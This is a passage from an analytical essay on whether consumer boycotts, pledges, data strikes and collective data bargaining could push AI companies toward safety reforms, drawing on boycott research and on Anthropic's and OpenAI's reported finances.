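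People who would leave on principle can be the first to go. Delacote (2011), in *Reasons for the (in)effectiveness of consumer boycotts*, describes them as almost automatic participants. If there are enough of them, they encourage undecided people to join. Otherwise, the boycott soon loses momentum. Esade's *Can individual consumers determine the success of a boycott?* reports similar research by a scholar named Hahn, in which committed consumers help a boycott overcome its high starting costs and campaign groups coordinate them.

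Delacote points out that consumers with strong environmental views may buy less in the first place, so a firm loses little when they join a boycott. The heaviest buyers could hurt the firm far more, but they are the least likely to join because they have the most to give up. A safety boycott of a chatbot could easily have the same problem if the people most worried about AI already used the chatbot sparingly.

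The problem Delacote describes matters less when customers pay flat fees. If every subscriber pays $20 a month, the company loses $18 a month when a light user who costs $2 to serve leaves, but saves $5 when a heavy user who costs $25 to serve leaves. Delacote's point applies much better to business customers and developers who pay for each request.

### Wanting everyone to leave

People may also keep using a product that they wish nobody used. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied this by asking more than 1,000 American college students to put prices on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks.

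Each student repeatedly chose between keeping the account and deactivating it for a stated sum. A computer would later draw an amount to offer, and only students who had agreed to deactivate for less could receive it. A student who held out for more than the minimum they would accept could therefore miss an offer they wanted, without any chance of raising the payment.

Students first priced leaving alone. They then priced leaving when the researchers had also asked all the other participants at their university to leave for money. Finally, they chose between keeping things as they were and taking every participant off the platform, themselves included. The researchers said they would carry out a mass deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the students at the university. These are the average prices that Bursztyn and colleagues report:

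| Situation, for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| Leaving after the others have been offered money to leave | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

On these averages, a TikTok user is $24 worse off than if nobody on campus used it. Quitting alone would make her another $55 worse off, or $79 in total, so she stays, even though she would pay for everyone to quit. This was less common on Instagram, where 46% of users would pay for everyone to quit, compared with 60% on TikTok.

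Some students may just dislike technology companies, or may have wanted their classmates to receive the payments. The researchers checked for a general dislike of phones and technology by repeating the experiment with navigation apps, which people mostly use by themselves. On average, students still wanted money to give those up together. In the survey reported in *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), only 5% preferred a world without navigation apps, compared with 57% for TikTok and 58% for Instagram. Users most often said they stayed on the platforms because they feared missing out.

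The prices are less certain for users in general because only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance that the mass deactivation would happen at only about 45%. Those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more for it, so these doubts may have led the study to underestimate the trap.

The middle row of the table matters most for a boycott. Only 8% of TikTok users and 14% of Instagram users would have left alone without payment. These shares rose to about 28% and 31% once the researchers had asked other students to leave as well, as a threshold model would suggest. But around 70% still wanted money, so many students who would have voted for everyone to leave would also have been tempted to stay behind. A more complete departure might have persuaded more of them, since Bursztyn and colleagues told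 participants to expect about 90% compliance, and students estimated that only 57% of their mutual friends on Instagram were at college.

Influential people might help to start a boycott. An article from the Australian university UNSW (2026) describes research on reluctant users who join a platform when the social disadvantages of staying away become too great. It identifies people with many followers, and influential people in smaller networks such as campuses, as potential instigators. Such people could presumably persuade others to leave a platform as well as join one.

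Chatbots are probably more like navigation apps than TikTok, in that their answers don't get much worse when a user's friends leave. Users can switch without losing touch with anyone, which makes it easier to be among the first to leave. But each departure also does less to encourage the next, because the product stays about as useful to those who remain. Organisers of a chatbot boycott would therefore have to rely more on conscience, social pressure and the belief that the boycott could succeed.

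Some network effects would remain. A team may share its saved work on one service, and developers build applications for services that have many users. A student who gives up chatbots altogether may also fall behind classmates who keep using them. This could trap students into using chatbots, even though they don't use them to meet friends. Switching to a rival chatbot would avoid most of that disadvantage.

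### Making it easier to leave

A close substitute makes leaving easier for all customers at once. Yakov Bart, a marketing professor at Northeastern University, says that brands are more vulnerable to boycotts when they are easily replaceable. Milk is easy to replace, and *Corporate Social Responsibility and Consumer Choice* estimates that a boycott of a large Korean dairy producer cut its sales by almost 8% over 12 months. That is a substantial loss, but most purchases continued even though other milk was available.

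Software customers often face a one-off switching cost as well. If a subscriber needs four hours to move her saved work and values her time at $20 an hour, the move takes $80 worth of her time. Adding $4 a month in inconvenience brings the total for a six-month boycott to $104. If she could export her data in a form the new service accepts and finish the move in half an hour, the total would fall to $34. Portable data would also make it easier for her to return, so the company would have more to gain by conceding.

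Customers also need to know what to avoid. Delacote thinks boycotts of cosmetics companies over animal testing are unlikely to succeed because the lists of companies to avoid contain hundreds of names, and few people will take such a list shopping. A boycott of a single chatbot is much easier to follow, unless the same company's model also runs inside other firms' products.

Customers know when they have won if they can check whether a company has met their demand. Hendel, Lach and Spiegel, in *Consumers’ activism*, studied an Israeli boycott of cottage cheese that people organised on Facebook in 2011 after its price rose steeply. They estimate that demand at the start would have been 30% higher without the boycott. Prices fell immediately and were still low six years later. Any shopper could check the price on the shelf. Customers could not so easily check whether a company had met a demand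 to "take safety seriously", but they could check whether it had published an outside tester's report before a release.

Organisers should also say what would end the boycott, so that the company knows which concession would bring customers back. Participants need to know this too, because if some return at different times for different reasons, they can set off the same unravelling as in the ten-customer example.

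Participation in a boycott is much harder to see online than outside a shop. Publishing a running total of participants can help, but a small total may discourage people early on, when the boycott most needs them.

*Out of Site* (Li, Alarcon and colleagues, 2018) describes a browser extension built to address several of these difficulties. The extension removed or flagged boycotted companies in Google and Amazon search results, interrupted visits to their websites, and showed participants how many people had joined and what the group had avoided. The researchers included their pilot testers' activity in the totals so that the first users would not see discouragingly low numbers.

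They tried the extension with two existing campaigns, one against companies with ties to Donald Trump or his family (GrabYourWallet) and one against animal testing. The first trial had 42 users, and the extension altered 660 web pages. The second had 45 users, including 26 from the first, and the extension altered 480 pages. Some users went to competitors as a result, including one who was searching for a book and visited other bookshops after the Amazon links disappeared. In interviews, users said they liked seeing the group's progress.

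But 17 users of the boycott extension made exceptions for companies they were supposed to be boycotting, 16 of them for Amazon. One person who uninstalled it complained of being unable to use normal shopping sites. These users had sought out a boycott tool, and nearly all who answered a survey already considered companies' ethics when they shopped. Less committed customers would probably also make exceptions for a company as convenient as Amazon.

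Li and colleagues recorded altered pages and visits but did not measure lost sales or include a comparison group without the tool. The trials therefore show that software can spare customers much of the effort of remembering a boycott, but not that it reduces a company's revenue. Such software might help less with a subscription, which a customer cancels only once, than with shopping, where she has to keep refusing to buy.

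### Promising to leave if others do

A conditional pledge is a promise to act that becomes binding only once a stated number of others have promised the same. All-or-nothing crowdfunding works similarly, since backers pay only if a project reaches its target. In 2014, the computer scientists Justin Cheng and Michael Bernstein presented Catalyst, a tool through which supporters agreed to attend an event only if enough others agreed too.

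A pledge can overcome the gap that stopped the ten customers. Suppose each signs a promise to cancel if all ten sign. The cautious customer who needed to see two departures no longer has to wait for a second one, because nine others will leave with her. Nobody risks being the only one to leave, and organisers learn how much support they have before anyone gives up the product.

A pledge needs a threshold high enough to change the company's decision but low enough to be reached. If the invented company would change its decision only after losing 250,000 subscribers, a pledge that takes effect at 20,000 would send people into a boycott they would probably lose, while one set at 2 million may never take effect. Organisers could offer several thresholds and let people choose, though those who chose the lowest would still risk joining a boycott that fails.

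Free riding remains a problem, since someone who expects the pledge to reach its target without her has a reason not to sign. Signers can also break their promise when it takes effect, and the TikTok and Instagram prices suggest that many would want to. Requiring signers to put down a deposit that they lose if they stay, or to let the organiser cancel on their behalf, would make the promise more reliable but put off people who are only mildly interested.

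### Letting each signer choose a demand

People who are worried about AI don't all want the same reform. *OpenAI Boycott Revisit*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a modular petition in which each signer chooses what OpenAI would have to do for them to end their boycott. One option would be the demands of the Right to Warn letter, which sought protection for AI company employees who speak up about risks. The post's product advice is dated, since it recommends switching to Claude because Sonnet 3.5 was better, but its argument about building a coalition could apply to any AI company.

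The main advantage of a modular petition is that more people could sign it. A campaign with one demand loses those who think the demand is too weak, too strong or irrelevant. The company could also learn from a modular petition how many customers each reform would bring back, which is much more useful than knowing only how many are angry.

But the company could choose the cheapest reform and ignore the rest. The invented company loses $12 a month for each subscriber who leaves, or $144 over a year. Suppose 500,000 people would stay away for a year unless the company met their demands. Of these, 200,000 want it to publish its own test results, which would cost $5 million. Another 200,000 want outside testing, which would cost $30 million, and the remaining 100,000 want it to stop releasing new models.

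Publishing the results would cost the company $5 million and prevent $28.8 million in losses, so it publishes them. Outside testing would prevent another $28.8 million in losses but cost $30 million, so it refuses. It also refuses to stop releasing models, because that would cost far more than the $14.4 million at stake.

A single demand for outside testing would succeed if more than about 208,000 people joined. If half of the people who preferred other demands accepted it as a compromise, 350,000 would take part, and refusing would cost the company $50.4 million. This boycott would be smaller than the modular petition's but would win the more expensive reform. If very few of them compromised, the single demand would fail, while the modular petition would at least get the test results published.

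The modular version works better when stronger reforms include weaker ones. Suppose outside testing also involved publishing the results, so that it satisfied both groups of 200,000. It would cost the company $30 million and save it $57.6 million, leaving it $27.6 million better off. Publishing its own results would leave it only $23.8 million better off, so it would now choose outside testing. Organisers might therefore propose a series of related reforms, each including the weaker ones, instead of a separate demand for every cause.

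The post also considers people who wanted more than the Right to Warn demands. If OpenAI met those demands, resubscribing would help a company they still thought dangerous, while staying away would mean changing their demands after the company had met them. Letting them choose a stronger demand at the start largely solves this problem, because the company then knows that a weaker reform won't bring them back. This works only if customers who chose the weaker reform return when they get it. If they don't, managers have less reason to believe the next petition.

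## What limits a boycott when the product can be copied at little cost?

The invented company lost $12 a month for each subscriber who left, because it lost the $20 fee but saved the $8 it had spent on serving them. A company that can copy its product more cheaply saves less when a customer leaves, so it loses more of the fee. But it can keep supplying its other customers, and it may replace the lost customer quickly.

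Economists call a good non-rival if one more person can use it without leaving less for anyone else. A recipe is non-rival, but milk is rival because the milk one person drinks is gone for everyone else. A good is excludable if its owner can keep out people who don't pay. A film on a streaming service is both non-rival and excludable, because a million viewers don't use it up but the service can still lock out anyone without a subscription.

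An AI model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its answers, are non-rival because a company can copy them onto as many machines as it likes. But the computing time needed to answer a request is rival, because a chip can handle only so many requests at once. A chatbot's marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer or request, is therefore low but not zero.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their main models' weights on servers they control, so they can exclude people who don't pay. Some other developers publish weights for anyone to download. Boycotting a free download takes no money from its developer, and even a developer that wanted to meet the boycotters' demands couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded.

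### What a lost customer costs

A manufacturer with a 30% margin that loses a $20 sale avoids $14 in costs, so it loses $6 in profit. A software firm with a 90% margin avoids only $2 in costs on a sale at the same price, so it loses $18. The software firm therefore loses as much profit from 100,000 lost sales as the manufacturer does from 300,000.

AI companies' margins have changed quickly. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published the prospectus for its planned share sale in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company had $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of the year and spent $2.38 billion serving customers, which left about 85% of its revenue. A year earlier, 12% was left. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, which left about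 43%, as Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. The OpenAI figures come from audited accounts first reported in Zitron (2026), *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and Zitron says the Financial Times verified them.

| Seller | Left after serving costs | Lost with a $20 sale |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (invented) | 30% | $6.00 |
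| Software firm (invented) | 90% | $18.00 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 12% | $2.40 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 43% | about $8.50 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 85% | $17.00 |

These are averages over light and heavy users. They also leave out partner fees and marketing. Including those would reduce Anthropic's 2026 figure to 66%, or $13.20.

A $20 sale was worth about seven times as much to Anthropic in early 2026 as a year before, so each departure cost it more. But its revenue had grown fourteenfold, so each customer was a much smaller part of the business. Growth like this can hide a sizeable boycott. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that customers who spent $100 a year earlier were now spending about $900 as a group, even after subtracting those who had left. If a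 boycott had removed a tenth of the original $100 and the rest had grown at the same rate, the group would still be spending about $810.

### Free users

OpenAI says more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, but only about 50 million, or one in 18, pay for it. OpenAI's $7.5 billion bill for 2025 works out to about 70 cents a month for each of 900 million users, which is roughly what the company would save when a free user left. The saving could be smaller, because paying customers probably account for much of the bill. It could also be larger, because ChatGPT had fewer users for most of 2025 and OpenAI may record some of the cost of free use elsewhere.

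Anthropic's free users are also a small expense. Tom's Hardware estimates that they cost at most $640 million in the first half of 2026, about 4% of revenue. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reports older projections with a similar proportion. They put the company's 2025 margin at 50% counting only paying users and 47% counting everyone.

Free users can still be worth keeping because some would have subscribed later. If one in 20 would have paid $20 a month for a year, then at OpenAI's 2025 margin the average free user would be worth about $5 in future profit. That is less than the roughly $8 OpenAI would save by not serving that user for a year, though a higher margin or a longer subscription would reverse the result.

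Advertising could also turn a free user's departure from a saving into a loss. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would show ads to some ChatGPT users in the United States, as the Bulgarian business site Investor.bg reported in *Приходите на OpenAI са надхвърлили 20 млрд. долара през 2025 г*. On the rough estimate above, losing a free user would cost the company money if that user brought in more than 70 cents a month from advertising.

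### Keeping the product on sale

If enough people stop buying milk, dairies produce less of it. But a company has already paid to train its AI model, and the whole model exists however many people use it. Suppose the software firm in the table loses nine million of its 10 million subscribers. The remaining million pay $20 million a month and cost $2 million to serve, so the firm earns $18 million a month by continuing to sell the product. It might never recover its development costs, and it might cancel the next version. But unless it gives in to the boycott, the current version stays available to everyone who still wants it.

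The firm could also cut its price to replace the subscribers who left. Suppose only 500,000 leave, which costs it $9 million a month. If it cuts the price to $19 for everyone, it gives up another $9.5 million a month from the subscribers who stayed, and it would need almost 1.1 million new ones to return to its old profit. A half-price offer for new customers only is cheaper. Each of them would bring in $8 a month after costs, so 500,000 would recover $4 million of the $9 million. The manufacturer can't recover its losses this way, because its product costs $14 to make and it would lose $4 on every half-price sale. A high margin means the firm loses more money with each departure, but it also leaves more room for discounts.

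Falling costs make discounts easier still. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cost customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5. It attributed the reduction to a lower price and better efficiency, and said it had preserved its margins. A company that can do this during a boycott has an inexpensive way to attract new customers, although Anthropic's reduction wasn't a response to one.

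When computing capacity is short, the company may not need a discount to replace a subscriber who leaves. Anthropic's prospectus says demand has consistently exceeded its available computing power. If a subscriber who pays $20 a month leaves and somebody else pays $18 for the same computing time, the company loses $2 a month, compared with $17 if nobody took the subscriber's place.

The company could also use the freed capacity itself. Anthropic treats its computing power as a single pool for training, research and customers, and it doesn't disclose how it divides the pool. If managers gave the spare chips to researchers, a boycott meant to slow the development of new models could speed it up a little.

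Shortages don't necessarily last. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver everything. That is more than twice Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $46 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic has to pay for much of this capacity whether or not anybody uses it. If demand fell short, a customer's departure would leave chips idle but save Anthropic little, so the company would lose nearly the whole $20. The same boycott could therefore do much more damage in a glut than in a shortage.

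### Harm that continues

In the earlier example of harm to outsiders, each user of a service caused $7 a month in expected harm to strangers. With 10 million users, that is $70 million a month. If 500,000 of them leave, the monthly harm falls by at most $3.5 million, and not at all if other people replace them. Even without replacements, the reduction may be smaller, because fraudsters have no reason to join a safety boycott and the people who leave are likely to be among the least harmful users.

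Some risks hardly depend on the number of customers. At least 66% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and its own use of Claude. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that using AI to speed up its own research could improve its models' capabilities faster than it can develop safety measures. Customers who leave can reduce this risk only if the lost revenue persuades the company to change what it does or leaves it unable to pay for as much research.

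### Do investors make customers irrelevant?

Some people who worry about AI think that cancelling a subscription can't affect research spending, because investors fund the research. They argue that if OpenAI needed another billion dollars, it could sell more shares. Losing subscribers might lower the share price, but then the existing owners would give up a slightly larger part of the company to raise the same amount.

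In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the investors got about 14.3% of the company. Had they valued it 10% lower, OpenAI could have raised the same amount by giving them 15.9%. Its research budget would have been the same, but the existing owners' shares would have been worth about $85 billion less. Executives and employees who own shares would have borne some of that loss, so they could have had a reason to concede to a boycott even though the company wasn't short of cash.

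The argument also fits some companies better than others. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue covered 38% of its operating costs, which were about $34 billion. Anthropic's operating loss in the first half of 2026 was $693 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, so revenue covered about 96% of its costs. Its customers were paying for most of its research as well as for their own use of Claude.

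Anthropic could still afford to lose many customers for a while. At the end of June 2026, it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments out of $141.1 billion raised, according to figures thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A boycott that removed a tenth of its revenue at the second-quarter rate would cost it about $3.9 billion a year after serving costs, or 3% of those reserves. Its position is less comfortable than this suggests, because its computing deals commit it to paying for growth that hasn't happened yet.

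The usual reply to the investor argument is that customer numbers determine what investors will pay. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was approaching $2 billion a month, or almost $24 billion a year, and the March valuation was about 35 times that annual figure. At that ratio, 100,000 subscribers who pay $240 a year account for $24 million in revenue but about $850 million of the company's value. This calculation is crude because investors are mainly paying for future growth. They might ignore a protest they expect to end soon, or react much more strongly if they thought it meant growth was over.

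In October 2026, some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, after it disclosed financial details at an investor event. Investors were also selling AI shares in general, so the drop can't be attributed to Anthropic's figures alone. In a narrower example, thezvi reports that prediction-market estimates of its value fell by about 4% on news that its third-quarter revenue had risen 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion. thezvi considered this disappointing by the company's standards.

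Investors may also keep funding a company for reasons that have little to do with subscribers. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell Claude. Anthropic has agreed to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon alone. These investors might tolerate a boycott by individuals, but they would probably notice if Anthropic lost several of the roughly 250 organisations that each spend at least $10 million a year with it. Losing customers can make raising money more expensive, especially just before a share sale, but a company with eager investors can usually still raise it.

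### Withholding data

Customers supply data as well as money, and they can withhold the data without leaving. Someone who depends on an online shop can keep buying from it but stop writing reviews. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways people can use a company's dependence on their data to put pressure on it. In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data. In data poisoning, they supply misleading data. In conscious data contribution, they give data to a competitor whose conduct they prefer.

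*Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated strikes against a film recommendation system. Its smaller dataset contained a million ratings by 6,040 people. If a person had liked 20 of the test films, the study counted how many of those 20 were in the system's top 20 recommendations. When nobody was on strike, these top recommendations included 77.4% of all the liked films.

When a random 30% of users deleted their data but kept using the service, the score fell only to 76.7%. When the same share also boycotted the service, it fell to 53.9%, because the researchers gave the system no credit for films that absent users would have liked. Losing those users but keeping their data would have lowered the score to about 54.2%, so the missing data accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the boycott's effect.

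The strike removed half the benefit of personalisation. It lowered the score by 0.7 points, and a simple list of films by average rating, with no personal data, scored only 1.4 points below the full system. Vincent and colleagues cite an estimate that personalisation brought Netflix $1 billion in revenue.

In a dataset with 20 times as many ratings, a 30% strike removed only 37% of the benefit, and the strikers bore most of the loss. People who hadn't joined lost 4.2% of the benefit, compared with 25.4% in the smaller dataset. The larger system had plenty of data from people with tastes like the strikers'. A strike on this scale is also hard to organise. Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* put 30% of Netflix's users at about 55 million people.

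Strikers are harder to replace if their tastes are unusual. When half of the horror fans in the smaller dataset withheld their data, the score for the remaining horror fans fell about seven times as much as it did for other users, but still by only 0.24%. A targeted strike might push some of the remaining fans towards a competitor, but it would make the service worse for the people most like the strikers.

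These simulations assumed that strikers could delete everything they had ever supplied and that the company would then retrain its system without it. A company may instead delete the records but keep a model trained on them, which *Data Leverage* calls "data laundering". Regulators can prevent this, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in 2021 when it made a company delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. Without such an order, a strike mostly affects future versions of the product.

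Withholding data would probably hurt chatbots less than film recommendations. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit, so people who had never been its customers produced much of the data. Withholding new conversations might still matter if a company relies on them to improve its product, but we can't tell how much from the film simulations.

Data poisoning can have a larger effect than a data strike, with less data. *Data Leverage* cites research in which altering less than 1% of a training set meaningfully changed a system's classifications. But companies work hard to detect bad data, and if they find and delete it, the campaign has achieved no more than a strike. Poisoning can also make a product worse for people outside the dispute, and it may be illegal.

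Data can be copied, which helps users who give theirs to a competitor because they can keep using the original service. Vincent and Hecht (2021) simulated this in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?* for four tasks, including recommending films and classifying images. When 20% of a large company's users gave their data to a small rival, the rival got at least 80% of the way to the best performance possible with everyone's data. The first contributions help a small company a lot, whereas losing the same data barely affects a large one. But the rival would still need money, computing power and customers, so better data might not make it a serious threat.

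### Bargaining over information

Organised groups could demand terms before they hand over new information. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users pool their rights and let trusted organisations negotiate with AI companies. They argue that the price of information tends towards zero in a competitive market because anyone who has it can copy it at trivial cost. A writer who alone refuses to sell has little power if the company can get similar text from someone else.

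The negotiations could cover payment, reporting requirements and limits on how companies use the resulting models, so a group could in principle bargain over safety as well as money. Hospitals, for example, might jointly license their records only for models that an outside tester had examined. Vincent and colleagues also suggest that groups with unpublished information could use it to test AI systems, since a model can't have learned the answers in training.

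The proposal identifies several obstacles to collective bargaining by data producers. Competition authorities may treat producers who negotiate together as a cartel, so the proposal calls for a safe harbour, a rule from regulators stating that such groups don't break antitrust law. The groups would need ways to estimate what their data is worth and track where it goes. They would also have to stop companies from getting the same information elsewhere without paying.

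The proposal is a policy argument and includes no trial showing that companies would accept such terms. It seems most promising for information that companies don't yet have and can't easily replace, such as the detailed health and genetic data that new organisations could manage under the proposal. People whose writing is already in a model's training data have much less to withhold.

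## How often have boycotts changed what companies do?

In the best-known counts, between a quarter and a little over a third of prominent American boycotts won some concession. That is more than one would expect given the free-riding problem. But few of these boycotts concerned dangerous products, and researchers have mostly counted campaigns that newspapers covered.

### How many companies gave in

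The psychologist Monroe Friedman studied 90 American boycotts from 1970 to 1980 and found that 24 of them, or 27%, had achieved at least some of their goals. In a later book, he documented that organisers had once tried mainly to cut a company's sales but increasingly sought news coverage of their criticism.

Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, has done much of the later work. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), he analysed boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 listed companies in his sample, 53 (37%) conceded to the boycotters' demands, according to a summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*.

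For a later paper on the same years, King counted 133 boycotts of 177 companies. Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) puts their success rate at about 25%. Some of the gap may come from counting companies in one figure and boycotts in the other. If three companies concede to the same boycott, they count as three conceding companies but one successful boycott.

Experts have summed up this record in opposite ways. In Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?*, King calls boycotts "pretty effective" at creating social change. Penn Today's *Boycotts rarely work, experts say amid Bud Light anti-trans backlash* reports that Maurice Schweitzer of the Wharton School thinks the vast majority of product boycotts fail. A success rate of around 30% is compatible with both views, because most boycotts fail, but three in ten is a good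 record for people who usually have no other way to influence a company.

A concession can also be small. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) describes a boycott of Toyota in May 2001 over an advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota logo set in his tooth. Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition demanded that Toyota pull the advertisement. Toyota soon did, and also announced plans to spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses. This was a clear win, but replacing an advertisement costs a car company very little. A technology firm would give up much more by delaying its main product for outside testing, so it would probably concede less often.

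The mix of grievances is another reason not to apply these rates directly to safety. In King's data for 1990–2005, religious complaints were the most common, at 23% of boycotts, followed by racial discrimination at 13%, the environment at 11%, labour issues at 10% and problems with consumer products at 9%. Some of the product complaints may have been about danger, but with only 133 boycotts in the data, there would be too few such cases to estimate a separate success rate for safety.

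### Why news coverage matters

In King's 2008 analysis, companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention. Coverage had a stronger effect on companies whose reputations had recently declined. A recent fall in sales made no statistically significant difference, according to the summary in NewsOne. King concluded that boycotts influence companies mainly by damaging their reputations, and may not need to reduce sales at all.

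Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* gives two reasons why boycotts rarely hurt sales. Shoppers buy out of habit, so even people who denounce a company in public may keep buying from it. The protesters may also not be customers. When PETA's animal-rights activists boycott KFC, the restaurants lose few sales because those activists weren't eating there anyway.

Some boycott organisers aim mainly to damage a company's reputation. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) describes a campaign by the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, against Heinz's StarKist tuna because the fishing killed dolphins. The group's director didn't claim that the boycott would noticeably reduce Heinz's revenue. He wanted the public to see Heinz, which had a caring, health-conscious image, as the world's largest slaughterer of dolphins. In 1990, Heinz agreed to stop buying tuna caught by methods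 that killed dolphins.

King's findings are good evidence that publicity matters, but weaker evidence that losing customers doesn't. The sales figures in his 2008 test are from before the boycott, so they don't measure how many sales the boycott took away. A company with rising sales might still give in because it expected to lose customers later. Bad publicity and lost sales are also hard to separate, since companies worry about their reputations partly because they want to keep attracting customers.

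In a 2011 paper, King separates two ways a boycott can hurt a company. Market disruption is damage to the company's ability to obtain and use money and other resources, which he measured by falls in its share price. Mediated disruption is damage to its image through third parties, which he measured by national news coverage. According to the Kellogg School of Management, share prices fell on average by half a percent after a boycott was announced and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage.

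For a large company, share-price falls of this size could matter far more than the lost sales. The invented subscription company takes in $2.4 billion a year. If investors valued it at $10 billion, a fall of half a percent would cost them $50 million on the first day, and each day of coverage would cost them another $70 million. Lost subscribers cost the company $6 million a month, and the delay the boycotters want would cost $30 million. Investors would want the company to concede immediately if they thought this would restore the share price.

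Conceding to a boycott may not restore a company's share price. Articles that mention a boycott also describe what provoked it, so investors may be reacting to the scandal, a likely lawsuit or the chance of new regulation. The link between coverage and concessions has a similar problem, since a company that gives in after heavy coverage may be responding to its employees or regulators rather than to the boycott.

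King found that formal organisations, public demonstrations and celebrity endorsements all brought boycotts more national media attention, but none affected the initial fall in the target's share price. That fall depended more on the target itself. Large companies were more vulnerable, while those with spare resources were better protected. Companies with excellent reputations avoided the initial fall but then attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as companies outside *Fortune* magazine's ranking of admired firms. King therefore thinks that a highly regarded company does better to concede early.

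Boycotts may have had a harder time getting attention since 2005. Werner (2017), in *The Boycott That Sunk Bill O'Reilly Has a Dangerous Downside*, notes that the six largest American newspapers mentioned only 213 boycotts between 1990 and 2007. GrabYourWallet, the campaign against companies with ties to Donald Trump, alone targeted more than 50 companies in a little over 200 days. King suggested in 2017 that companies might do better to wait, because a boycott could be in the news one day and gone the next. If he is right, the success rates from the 1990s probably overstate an ordinary boycott's chances today.

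### Good works instead of concessions

Companies can also respond to bad publicity by promoting their good works. McDonnell and King examined 221 activist boycotts of listed companies between 1990 and 2005. They counted each company's press releases about charity, disaster relief, diversity, the environment and other good works in the six months before each boycott began and the six months after.

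After a boycott, the average number of press releases about a company's good works rose from 2.4 to 3.4. Companies did not issue significantly more press releases on other subjects. To rule out a general trend, McDonnell and King compared the boycotted companies with similar ones that had not been boycotted, and they concluded that boycotts did increase these announcements. None of the press releases that followed a boycott mentioned the boycott.

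Companies generally made more of these announcements when the boycott got more coverage, when they had a better reputation to protect or when they already made them often. But highly regarded companies that had already publicised a lot of good works were less likely to announce more, perhaps because they thought their reputations were safe.

Managers have described deliberately responding to boycotts with publicity. *Strategic Guidelines for Responding to Consumer Boycotts* (Garrett, 1987) drew on telephone interviews with managers at 23 boycotted organisations. One said that the company had started issuing press releases about its work on the disputed problem, which it had never done before. Burger King went further in 1990, when a Christian group boycotted it for sponsoring television shows that the group considered violent and anti-Christian. After two months, the company ran advertisements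 in national newspapers declaring its support for "traditional American values on television".

A technology firm could likewise respond to a boycott by funding safety research while releasing the disputed product on schedule. Someone who counted only its announcements might think that the boycott had worked. But McDonnell and King didn't measure how often companies substituted good works for the change that boycotters wanted. A company could issue press releases about its good works and also make that change.

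Symbolic gestures sometimes lead to real changes. In Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change*, King describes companies that only want to protect themselves from further attacks but end up making change possible. A company might set up a social responsibility committee to calm its critics and later find that the committee's members expect to be consulted. This could take years, so a researcher who checks for a concession after six months would miss it.

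Werner and Mary-Hunter McDonnell found that politicians distance themselves from boycotted companies, but that the companies still approach politicians in ways that require less disclosure and are harder for the public to trace. A boycott over safety could therefore win a public promise while the company quietly lobbied against a law that would make the promise binding.

### What boycotts do to sales

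The most extensive recent evidence on sales comes from the accounting researchers Danye Wang, Svenja Dube and Hye Seung Lee. They studied what shoppers did in the days and weeks after the media reported that a retailer had behaved badly on environmental, social or governance issues. Their data covered store visits and credit and debit card spending for more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020.

Shoppers hardly reacted. The University of Iowa (2026), where Wang works, reports that the shops often lost less than one visit a day and that visits almost always returned to normal within six weeks. In many markets, new shoppers made up for those who stayed away. Even in markets where people cared most about such issues, spending was only about 3% lower than in other markets.

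A loss of this size would not make the invented company concede. If 3% of its 10 million subscribers left for six weeks, it would lose about $8.3 million in fees but save about $3.3 million on serving them. The net loss of $5 million is far less than the $30 million cost of conceding. But boycotters have one advantage with subscriptions. Habit brings shoppers back to their usual supermarket once their anger fades, but it may keep away subscribers who have cancelled, because they would have to sign up again.

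The results also apply to bad news in general, whether or not anyone had called for a boycott. Many of the stories probably reached few shoppers, and an average can hide rare large losses. If one retailer in 50 lost a fifth of its sales and the others lost nothing, the average loss would be only 0.4%. Shopping records also don't include the companies' responses, so we can't use them to measure how often customers won a concession.

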